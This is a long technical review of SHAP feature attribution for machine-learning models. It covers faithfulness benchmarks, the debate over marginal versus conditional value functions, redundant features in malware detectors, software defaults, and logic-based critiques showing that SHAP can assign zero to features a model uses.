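Intervening on a model's internal components is the most direct way to test claims about its computation. In the experiment with GPT-2 Small, Xie and Al-Moubayed had to convert the sparse autoencoder's features back into the model's activations after each change. This conversion introduces its own errors, so they compared each result with a run that had the same conversion but no changed features.

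They also checked whether their measure of the output worked. They deleted the only emotional word from some sentences and added an emotional clause to some neutral ones, so they knew which way the output should move. It moved in the expected direction for 77 percent of the deletions and 70 percent of the additions. A weak correlation between scores and effects could therefore come partly from a noisy measure. Validity also matters when changes are made inside the model, and Madsen and colleagues require changed internal variables to stay within the range observed in normal use or sampled during training.

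### The benchmark of 21 metrics

Lundberg and colleagues tested their tree explainer against other methods with 21 metrics. The benchmark covered eight explanation methods, three types of model and three datasets, one from patients with kidney disease and two synthetic. The tree explainer performed best overall on all three datasets.

| Type of metric | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 1 | Time needed to explain 1,000 predictions |
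| Local accuracy | 1 | Whether the scores add up to the prediction |
| Consistency | 1 | Whether the method guarantees the consistency axiom |
| Keeping or removing features | 18 | Whether the ranking finds the features that raise the output, lower it or matter most for accuracy |

Running time has no bearing on faithfulness, and exact SHAP values satisfy local accuracy and consistency by construction. Any evidence of faithfulness has to come from the other 18 metrics. These combine two procedures (keeping or removing the top features), three rankings (most positive, most negative and largest absolute effect) and three ways to hide a feature:

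- Masking replaces it with its mean.
- Resampling replaces it with values from 100 random training rows and averages the outputs.
- Imputation estimates it from the remaining features, using the correlations in the data.

Resampling is the same rule that marginal SHAP uses to fill in unknown features. When the test keeps a set of features $S$, the average output is an estimate of $v(S)$, the quantity from which SHAP values are calculated. In an additive model,

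$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

The features with the largest SHAP values therefore give the highest output that any set of that size can reach. No other method can score higher than marginal SHAP, because the test measures exactly what SHAP calculates. In models with interactions, another method may score higher, but SHAP and the test still rely on the same averages.

The circularity is only partial. Twelve of the 18 metrics use masking or imputation, while the tree explainer by default handles unknown features by following the branches of the tree, weighted by the number of training cases in each. The explainer succeeds with three ways of hiding features, which is some evidence that the result does not depend on one of them. But masking gives the same results as resampling in a linear model, and imputation approximates the rule of conditional SHAP. Lundberg and colleagues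 acknowledge that imputation favors methods that give credit to correlated features. They left out retraining because they thought it could mislead. None of the metrics measures the effect of a small change to a feature or of a change inside the model.

The benchmark gives good evidence that the tree explainer finds features whose presence or absence, in this sense, changes the output. It also gives a fair comparison with slower methods that estimate the same Shapley values from samples. The published chart is less useful for judging the size of any advantage, because it rescales each metric from the worst method to the best, which makes a small advantage look large.

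The 12 user-study scenarios tested whether explanation methods agree with human judgment. Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to divide a patient's "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache. The scenarios covered four simple models, with three patients for each. Fever and cough each added 2 points to the score, and headache added none. Three of the models also added 6 points under some condition, such as having both fever and cough. The participants' consensus served as the correct answer. The Shapley-based methods matched it in all 12 scenarios, while the Saabas method differed significantly in several.

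This tests plausibility, and it is not a very demanding test. One of the three patients had only a headache, so the score was zero in all four models and there was no credit to divide. Another had a cough and a headache, so all the credit belonged to the cough. Only the patient with all three symptoms required a choice about how to divide the credit. In the model that adds 6 points for having both fever and cough, that patient scores 10. Starting from no symptoms, fever adds 2 points if it is added before cough and 8 if it is added after, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, 5, and so is that of cough. The two symptoms play identical roles in all four models, so any method that treats them alike and ignores headache would give the same answer.

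Headache gets zero credit because it doesn't affect the models' output, and a method that gave it any credit would be unfaithful to them. Dividing the extra 6 points equally is a convention. The participants' agreement with SHAP shows that people find this division natural, but nothing in the model makes it correct.

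## Whether SHAP should follow the model or the data

Every version of SHAP splits interactions equally by convention, but the versions differ in their value function. If features are correlated, one value function can imply that a model uses a feature while another implies that it doesn't. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which value function is right.

### The value functions and the uniqueness theorem

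The simplest value function fills in unknown features from one fixed input $x'$, called a baseline:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

Marginal SHAP draws the baseline at random from the data and averages the outputs:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Conditional SHAP averages only over inputs that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

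A single baseline makes the comparison explicit, but someone has to choose it. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), an example that Sarpong and Commey use, the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature a value of 1/2. The baseline (1, 0) gives $x_1$ a value of 0 and $x_2$ a value of 1, because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard being able to choose the baseline as useful. A rejected loan applicant can't become younger, so a lender could choose a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age then gets a value of 0, and the explanation covers only things the applicant might change.

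Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not settle the choice, because its axioms concern the value function $v$, while people usually want guarantees about the model $f$. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. With a single baseline or marginal draws, a feature that the model ignores never adds anything, so it gets zero. (A feature that the model uses can also get zero.) With conditional draws, an ignored feature may carry information about one that the model uses. Learning its value then changes the expected prediction, so the feature adds something to $v$ and gets credit. The axiom still holds for $v$, but it no longer guarantees that ignored features get zero, which is what most readers take it to mean.

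Sundararajan and Najmi studied a linear model of diabetes progression that did not use seven of its ten features, and found that conditional SHAP still gave those seven non-zero values. They also proved that the single-baseline version of SHAP is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms about the model $f$ itself. However, the theorem takes the baseline as given, so it does not settle which baseline to use.

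A further problem with conditional SHAP is that it can give every feature equal credit when the analyst estimates it directly from the rows of a dataset. This happens when each of an applicant's feature values is unique in the data, so that any one of them identifies the applicant's row. The first feature added then gets all the credit, whichever it is, and averaging over the orders gives the same result as the equal-share method described earlier. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in continuous data is enough to cause this. Counting nearby rows as matches avoids the problem, but the SHAP values then depend on how near a row must be to count.

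### Three models that the data cannot tell apart

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. One model predicts $x_1$, another predicts $x_2$ and a third predicts $(x_1+x_2)/2$. All three return the same output for every input in the data. The first is the example with which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal SHAP. Its coalitions at the input (1, 1) have these values:

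| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2=1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ in the third row. Marginal SHAP keeps $x_2$ at 1 and draws $x_1$ without regard to $x_2$, so the expected prediction stays at 0.5. Conditional SHAP draws $x_1$ given $x_2=1$, which forces $x_1$ to be 1 and raises the expected prediction to 1. In the marginal version, $x_1$ adds 0.5 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing. In the conditional version, whichever feature is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 0.25 over the two orders. The same calculation for the other two models gives the remaining results.

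| Model | Marginal SHAP values at (1, 1) | Conditional SHAP values at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

At (0, 0), the only other input in the data, every value has the same size and the opposite sign, so the global SHAP importances are the numbers in the table. Local and global explanations agree perfectly within each version, but the two versions differ on whether the first model uses $x_2$.

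The disagreement comes entirely from off-support inputs, which are combinations of feature values that do not occur in the data. At (0, 1), for example, the first model returns 0 and the second returns 1. Marginal SHAP reflects this difference because it evaluates the models on such inputs, and conditional SHAP does not. If the goal is to explain the function over all possible inputs, marginal SHAP is right to distinguish the models, and conditional SHAP is wrong to credit $x_2$ in the first. But the models are the same if the goal is to explain how the prediction varies across inputs that actually occur, so there is no difference for SHAP to show.

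The name "marginal" also leaves open the smaller choice of whether to draw all the unknown features from one row of the data or each from a different row. Sundararajan and Najmi show that these are different games. With the two identical bits and the model $x_1x_2$, the mean prediction is 0.5 if both bits come from the same row and 0.25 if they come from separate rows. At (1, 1), each feature gets 0.25 in the first case and 0.375 in the second.

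### The case for marginal SHAP

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in 2017 with conditional expectations. Because these are hard to compute, they assumed that features were independent and approximated the expectations with marginal draws. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is actually the right quantity, and that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates is a mistake.

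Their argument is causal. Observing that $x_1$ is 1 in the duplicated example reveals that $x_2$ is 1, but setting the model's first input to 1 leaves its second input as it was. Someone who wants to know what an input does to the output should ask what happens when it is set. In the notation of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, an intervention that sets the features in $S$ gives

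$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why marginal SHAP is also called interventional.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of the person from the number entered into the program. They use this distinction to answer the objection that real features affect each other, so that a person can't gain twenty kilos and keep the same body mass index. Anyone can enter a new weight into the program and leave the old body mass index in place. The program will return an output, and the inputs cause that output regardless of how the features affect each other in the world. The argument is therefore sound for claims about the program, but it doesn't support claims about what would happen to the person.

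Conditional values can badly mislead someone who reads them as effects of an input, as an example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows. A model predicts $100x+y$, and the data contain the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x$ stays at 1 raises the prediction by 1.

| Input $(x,y)$ | Prediction | Marginal SHAP value of $y$ | Conditional SHAP value of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
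| (1, 0) | 100 | −0.67 | 16.08 |
| (1, 1) | 101 | 0.33 | −7.92 |

The marginal value rises by 1, but the conditional value falls by 24, because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$ and so implies a high prediction. Most of the conditional value of $y$ comes from the information $y$ gives about $x$.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models on simulated data and smartphone sensor data, and marginal SHAP values had smaller errors than conditional ones. This adds little to the argument because they took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is what marginal SHAP computes for any linear model.

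### The case for respecting dependence

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that the value of a coalition should be close to the model's prediction for this case, as estimated by someone who knows only those features. The conditional expectation is the estimate with the lowest expected squared error. Someone who knows that an applicant has a high income would not assume that the applicant's savings are typical of the whole population, as marginal SHAP does.

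Conditional distributions are difficult to estimate in practice. Aas and colleagues tried fitting a normal distribution, fitting a more flexible variant of it, and giving more weight to data rows that resemble the known values. The weighting method worked well when only a few features were known, and the fitted distributions did better when many were. In simulations with three normally distributed features and a linear model, KernelSHAP, which uses marginal draws, was less accurate than all the alternatives once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05.

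"Accurate" here means close to the true conditional values. The experiment shows that marginal draws estimate conditional SHAP poorly, even at low correlations. In the experiments of Janzing and colleagues, the marginal answer was correct by definition. Because both sets of experiments assume which values are correct, neither can help to choose between marginal and conditional SHAP.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, offer evidence that assumes the answer less directly. Their first concern is that models behave unpredictably on inputs outside the data's support. A neural network has learned nothing about an image that combines pixels from two different handwritten digits, so its output for such an image may be close to arbitrary. Marginal SHAP still averages these outputs into the explanation.

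Frye and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known pattern. Each of 10,000 cases had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden bit. In 1 percent of cases, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features had the five largest SHAP values. Marginal SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional SHAP was wrong far less often. Marginal SHAP mixes features from different cases, which breaks the correlation between them. The model's outputs showed that this mixing produced new outliers, so marginal SHAP was comparing each real outlier with other outliers.

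This is good evidence that marginal SHAP can fail to identify what makes a case unusual. An advocate of marginal SHAP could argue that the values correctly describe a detector that reacts to every broken correlation, including those SHAP creates. But a user who asks why a transaction was flagged as abnormal wants to know how it differs from real transactions.

The second concern is that a developer can hide a feature's influence from marginal SHAP values. If the feature can be calculated from the others, the developer can replace it with that calculation without changing the model's outputs on real data. The feature's marginal SHAP value is then zero. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5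 percent of the data. Its global marginal value for sex was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks.

A SHAP value of zero for sex correctly describes the second network's function, since changing the entry for sex no longer changes the output. But it could mislead a reader into concluding that the treatment of men and women has changed. Conditional SHAP avoids that mistake, but it can't identify the reason for a non-zero value. Sex would get credit in a network that had learned to reconstruct it from other features, and also in one that used only hours worked, if men and women in the data worked different hours.

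Frye and colleagues also explain that if a model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, the conditional value of a coalition is the true probability of the outcome given the known features. They checked this with survey data on drug use, using ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and used Shapley's formula to divide the gains in accuracy among the answers. The result matched the global conditional values of a single forest trained on all ten answers. This property is attractive for studying drug use but is a limitation when auditing a particular forest, because every equally accurate forest would get nearly the same explanation.

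### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and colleagues conclude that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general. They recommend marginal SHAP for understanding a particular model and conditional SHAP for learning about the world through a model. They support each recommendation with one application.

The first used loans from LendingClub, an online lending platform. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds, to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, then replaced the values of up to ten of them with the feature means, one after another, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much further when the ranking came from marginal SHAP.

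The size of the gap shows how much credit conditional SHAP gave to features that do little or nothing in the model, but its direction was certain in advance, because for a linear model this test measures exactly what marginal SHAP calculates. The test also changes one input at a time, whereas an applicant who closes a bank account may change several other features too.

In the second application, the researchers looked for genes that influence how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. They used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes but simulated the response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes affected it. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others, and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value. At each position in the ranking, conditional SHAP had found more of the 40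 genes than marginal SHAP, and both did better than chance.

The lasso may keep a gene that has no influence on the response and drop a correlated gene that influences it. Marginal SHAP then gives the dropped gene a value of zero, which describes the lasso correctly but doesn't help a biologist find the influential gene. Conditional SHAP spreads the credit over the whole correlated group. This also gives credit to genes that have no influence, so its success depends on how the real genes are correlated and how the researchers simulated the response.

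Chen and colleagues found a faster solution to the same problem. They replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, and explained it with marginal SHAP. This worked about as well as conditional SHAP on the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing for conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop. A biologist may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation method.

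Their position still requires saying what a value means. In another example, they trained a linear model of mortality on four features, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index as a fifth feature in the explanation, conditional SHAP gave it credit and reduced the credit of the others. They think this could help find hidden bias, although they add that a simple correlation analysis could also reveal features that stand in for an omitted one. A chart of these values titled "what the model uses" would be false, because the model does not use body mass index.

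Chen and colleagues favour marginal SHAP for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. That seems right for explaining the model's input-output function. But when features are strongly correlated, the function includes behaviour that no real case will ever trigger, and a bank or hospital may not care about that behaviour.

### Objections to both versions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Marginal SHAP depends on the model's output on inputs unlike its training data. Their example is a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the first two. Marginal SHAP fills in the third feature from other rows, so it almost always evaluates the model on inputs where that feature doesn't equal the product.

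Conditional SHAP avoids such inputs, but its values depend on which features the analyst counts as players. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a dataset with features $A$, $B$ and $C$, where $C$ is a copy of $B$. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent fair bits and the model predicts the product $AB$. When all the features equal 1, the prediction exceeds the mean prediction by 0.75.

| Features in the explanation | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
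|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.375 | 0.375 | |
| $A$, $B$ and $C$ | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Adding the copy makes $A$ the most important feature, although the model and the prediction are the same. Adding the shares of $B$ and $C$ does not repair the explanation, because they come to 0.333 instead of 0.375. With three players, $A$ is more likely to arrive after at least one of the copies, so it more often completes the product and gets the credit. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same function could report different numbers for a sensitive feature if only one of them included a perfect proxy for it.

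The same dependence on the list of features explains a claim by Sundararajan and Najmi that conditional SHAP breaks linearity. In their example, the share of $y$ in the model $y^2+x$ is not the sum of its shares in $y^2$ and $x$. But they explain the two simple models with one feature each and the combined model with two. Explaining all three models with both features gives $y$ a share of 11.25 in $y^2$ and 2 in $x$, which add up to its share of 13.25 in the combined model.

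Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance, except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply that each version of Shapley values is meaningful in its proper context. Both positions require the analyst to state a precise question first, and they differ mainly over how often people who use SHAP have done so.

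A third group wants SHAP to follow real-world causes. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a feature $X_1$ that influences another feature $X_2$. Marginal SHAP sets $X_1$ and leaves $X_2$ as it was, so it misses $X_1$'s effect through $X_2$. Conditional SHAP includes that effect, but it also lets a known value of $X_2$ change the expected value of $X_1$, as though $X_2$ could influence $X_1$. Their method gives credit to the individual causal links between features.

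Attribution that accounts for causal links between features requires a diagram of those links, which the data alone may not provide. In the duplicated-feature example, the output of the model that predicts $x_2$ would be attributed partly to $x_1$ if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, but not at all if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, even though the data are identical in both cases.

### Redundant features in malware detection

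In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (September 2026), Mohseni, Raff and Gaur apply these objections to malicious-software detectors that inspect a Windows program file without running it. The features include how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, and what text the file contains. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and can disguise it, changes all of these together, so many features partly duplicate each other.

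Mohseni and colleagues prove what exact redundancy does to conditional SHAP. Suppose $m$ features $R_1,\dots,R_m$ each reveal the same hidden factor completely, and the model uses only the first, so that $f=g(R_1)$. As soon as any one of the features is known, the hidden factor is known too, and so is the prediction. Whichever feature arrives first therefore adds the whole difference between the prediction and the mean, and the later ones add nothing. Each feature arrives first in one of every $m$ orders, so

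$$\phi_{R_j}=\frac{g(R_1)-\mathbb{E}[g(R_1)]}{m}\qquad\text{for every } j$$

The duplicated bit is the case $m=2$, where a difference of 0.5 is split into 0.25 for each feature. With ten copies of the bit, each would get 0.05, including the nine that the model ignores.

The dilution also affects the global ranking. If a signal with an importance of 1 appears in five redundant columns, each column gets 0.2 and ranks below an unrelated feature with 0.3. Aas and colleagues propose summing the values of dependent features and presenting them as a group. This restores the full 1 here, because the model uses nothing else, but in Kumar and colleagues' product example the sum of the copies still fell short.

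Partial redundancy has a similar effect. If a model uses $B$ and ignores a correlated feature $R$, the conditional value of $R$ is half the change in the expected prediction from knowing $R$, so its sign can depend on the dataset. Suppose a detector outputs $B$, a fair bit, and $R$ matches $B$ in 90 percent of files. When $R$ is 1, its value is (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2. If $R$ instead matches $B$ in only 10 percent of files, the value for the same file and detector is −0.2. An analyst could read the first value as evidence that the file is malicious and the second as evidence that it is benign, although the detector ignores $R$ in both cases.

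To test the dilution, the researchers added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018, a public malware dataset, and explained two accurate boosted-tree detectors, LightGBM and XGBoost. For 20 features with one copy each, the originals' total attribution in LightGBM fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5 percent, and the copies received 2.26. The proof implies a loss of 50 percent for $m=2$. As the number of added copies rose to 100, the loss in LightGBM settled between 40 and 50 percent. In XGBoost the loss was erratic, with some groups of features losing more than 80 percent and others gaining.

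Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed and attribute the whole change to the explanation. This seems inconsistent with their account of the results, which refers to which of several identical copies each detector's trees split on. Those splits are set only during training, so Mohseni and colleagues appear to have retrained the detectors on the enlarged tables. If so, the new detectors may actually use the copies. In the duplicated example, this would be like replacing the model $x_1$ with $(x_1+x_2)/2$, for which marginal SHAP also gives each feature half the credit.

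The test therefore shows that redundant columns can shift credit without changing accuracy, but it does not isolate the effect of conditional SHAP on an unchanged model. The proof establishes that effect if the redundancy and the computed conditional values are both exact.

### Which version the software computes

Many people who use SHAP rely on the software's default value function. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, the original TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went down it. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that this assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

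Researchers disagree about how to classify this version of TreeSHAP. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional but note that it can't give credit to a feature that appears in no tree. In the duplicated example, a tree that tests only $x_1$ would get the values (0.5, 0), which is the marginal answer. In the LSD data of Frye and colleagues, where the true conditional values were available for comparison, TreeSHAP roughly followed the marginal values instead, though it gave somewhat more credit to the most predictive feature because trees tend to test that feature first. It is best to treat it as separate from both the marginal and conditional versions.

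In a footnote, Janzing and colleagues mention that the package later switched to marginal SHAP. On GitHub, a commenter who refers to the 2017 paper as their own work uses the causal argument to defend marginal draws and links to Janzing and colleagues' paper.

The default changed again in version 0.47. SHAP's documentation for the tree explainer now gives it as "auto", which uses marginal SHAP if the user supplies background data and the tree-path method otherwise. The older documentation gives "interventional" as the default but already lists the tree-path method for users who supply no data. In both versions, the result can therefore depend on whether the user supplies background data, which is an optional argument.

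A small tree shows how much this can matter. It tests $x_1$, then $x_2$, and returns 1 only if both are 1. Suppose the two bits agree in nearly every training case. At (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives each feature about 0.25. The tree-path method gives about 0.5 to $x_1$ and almost nothing to $x_2$, because nearly all training cases that pass the first test also pass the second. If the tree tested $x_2$ first, its outputs would be the same but the tree-path values would swap.

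Two reports can therefore present "SHAP values" for the same tree and prediction but differ on whether $x_2$ matters. A reader can't detect the cause from the charts, since each report's bar chart will match its own local explanations. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state the value function and the reference data along with the attributions. For tree models, authors should also state the package version and whether background data was used.

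## When a SHAP value of zero hides a feature the model uses

Even after a value function is chosen, a feature that the model uses can get a SHAP value of zero at a single input. With marginal SHAP, it can get zero at every input in the data.

### Zero at one input

The first case can arise even if the features are independent, so that marginal and conditional SHAP coincide. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent fair coin flips, and the model returns these values:

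| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | 4 | 0 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |

When $x_1$ is 1, the model returns 1 whatever $x_2$ is, so $x_1$ alone determines the output at the input (1, 1). Changing $x_1$ there would lower the prediction to 0.

Yet $x_1$ has a SHAP value of zero there. The mean prediction is 1.5. Adding $x_1$ first lowers the expected prediction to 1, a contribution of −0.5. If $x_2$ is added first, the expected prediction falls to 0.5, the average of 0 and 1, and adding $x_1$ then raises it to 1, a contribution of +0.5. These two contributions average to zero. $x_2$ contributes −1 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its SHAP value is −0.5. Equivalently, $x_1$ has a main effect of −0.5, which is canceled by its half of the interaction, +0.5.

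| Input | Prediction | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.5 | 1 |

The global chart and the local explanation at (1, 1) both rank $x_2$ first. A reader who treats this agreement as a check would be more confident that $x_2$ is what matters for this prediction, even though changing $x_2$ alone cannot change the prediction.

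The zero depends on the model's output at (0, 0), an input that has neither feature value in common with (1, 1). If $a$ stands for that output and the other three outputs stay the same, the SHAP values at (1, 1) are

$$\phi_1=\frac{4-a}{8},\qquad \phi_2=-\frac{a}{8}$$

With $a=0$ they are 0.5 and 0, and with $a=12$ they are −1 and −1.5. Changing one feature at (1, 1) has the same effect in all these models.

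The zero also depends on how common each value is. If $x_2$ were 1 in 60 percent of cases instead of half, the SHAP value of $x_1$ at (1, 1) would be 0.1, and at 40 percent it would be −0.1. Exact zeros should therefore be rare on real data, but values close to zero don't require such a precise balance and can mislead a reader just as much.

### A standard from logic

Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have argued since 2023 that cases like this one show SHAP to be inadequate as a measure of feature importance. They compare SHAP values with abductive explanations, a concept from logic. A set of features $S$ guarantees the model's prediction at the input $x$ if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take:

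$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_S=x_S$$

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction: removing any feature from the set loses the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. At (1, 1) in the four-value example, the only abductive explanation consists of $x_1$, so $x_1$ is the only relevant feature. Yet its SHAP value is zero, while the irrelevant feature has a SHAP value of −0.5. For OR at (1, 1), either bit alone guarantees the output, so both are relevant.

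In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) first compared the shap package's estimates with exact Shapley values, using classifiers simple enough for exact calculation. The two rankings of features almost never matched, which is a problem of estimation. They then turned to abductive explanations as another way to judge importance, and found that even the exact values were nonzero for some irrelevant features and zero for some relevant ones.

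*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example of a relevant feature with a SHAP value of zero. The model has three binary features and uses $x_3$ as a switch, returning $x_1$ if $x_3$ is 0 and $x_2$ if $x_3$ is 1. At (1, 1, 1), with all inputs equally likely, the SHAP values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0.125, 0.375 and 0.

If only $x_1=1$ is known, the expected prediction is 0.75. Learning that $x_3=1$ lowers it to 0.5, because $x_1$ then no longer affects the output. If only $x_2=1$ is known, learning that $x_3=1$ raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1, because $x_2$ then determines the output. These two contributions cancel, and $x_3$ adds nothing to the other coalitions, so its SHAP value is zero. But $x_3$ is relevant, because $x_2=1$ and $x_3=1$ together guarantee an output of 1 and neither does so alone. We can replace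 $x_1$ and $x_2$ with two copies of any larger yes-or-no function, each with its own inputs. The switch $x_3$ still gets zero when both copies return 1 and their inputs have the same values.

SHAP can also make the opposite error and give an irrelevant feature the largest value. Another of their models has four features and returns 1 only if $x_4$ is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1), $x_4$ is irrelevant because the first three features are all 1, so the model returns 0 whatever $x_4$ is. Yet $x_4$ has the largest SHAP value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there are functions for which SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature first.

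These proofs do not show how common the errors are. For five features, their lower bound guarantees only 14 functions in which a relevant feature gets zero, out of about 4.3 billion functions of five bits, though they describe their bounds as loose. A full count for four bits gives a better idea. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, set out a short version of the argument, which they then revised for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The revised article, *Explainability is Not a Game*, includes a count over all non-constant functions of four bits:

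| Problem | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero SHAP value | more than 99% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one | more than 55% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks above all others | 1.9% |

None of these functions shows the complete reversal of the four-value example, in which every relevant feature gets a SHAP value of zero and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero one. The article's example of a complete reversal is a model with more than two possible outputs. It predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. For honours students, it always predicts 1. For other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for the remaining arts students, and 0 for those who don't study arts. A second model is identical except that it predicts 3 instead of 7 and 2 instead of 4. Both models predict 1 for an honours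 student from an urban household who studies sciences.

| Prediction for other arts students | Honours | Urban household | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 4 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.22 |

Honours status alone guarantees the prediction in both models, but its SHAP value in the first is zero. The article calls the reason for the change "inscrutable", though the calculation shows where it comes from. The first model's mean prediction is 1.42, so learning that a student has honours status lowers the expected prediction to 1 if nothing else is known. If the student is already known to study sciences, it raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1. Over all the orders in which the features can be revealed, such increases and decreases cancel. The second model's mean prediction is 0.92, so honours status raises the expected prediction even when it is revealed first.

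SHAP can give a zero to a feature the model uses even without the abrupt jumps in these small tables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows this with Lipschitz-continuous models, whose output cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a family of such models with two features between 0 and 2. At (1, 1), changing $x_2$ alone leaves the output at 1, while raising $x_1$ alone steadily increases it. Yet the SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero, and that of $x_2$ equals a parameter that one can set to any positive number.

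### What guarantees a prediction and what moves it

A defender of SHAP can reply that the two approaches measure different things. Relevance depends on which feature values guarantee a prediction, while a SHAP value is a feature's share of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

Suppose a lender's model approves a loan only if the applicant has a sufficient income and no past default. The two conditions are independent, and each holds for half of all applicants. An applicant with a sufficient income and a past default is rejected, so the output is 0.25 below the average approval rate. SHAP assigns −0.375 to the default and +0.125 to the income. The income is logically irrelevant because the default guarantees a rejection at any income, so the +0.125 is an error by the critics' standard. But the income also counted in the applicant's favour, since applicants with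 a sufficient income have a better chance of approval than average. Such mild errors help to explain how more than 99 percent of functions can fail the critics' test.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate the reply that SHAP values and relevance merely measure different things. They argue that an irrelevant feature should have no importance because it never appears in a set of changes that alters the prediction and contains only necessary changes, while every relevant feature appears in at least one such set. For example, the rejected applicant would have to clear the default, and a higher income would not help. This is a good reason to prefer relevance when advising the applicant, but a weaker objection to SHAP values used only to compare the applicant with the average.

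The reply is less successful for a relevant feature with a value of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva cite a statement by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that a feature without influence gets a contribution of zero. They also take zero to indicate no contribution, as many people who look at a SHAP chart probably do, but the statement doesn't imply this converse. The four-value example disproves the converse without violating the axioms, because −0.5 and +0.5 do average zero.

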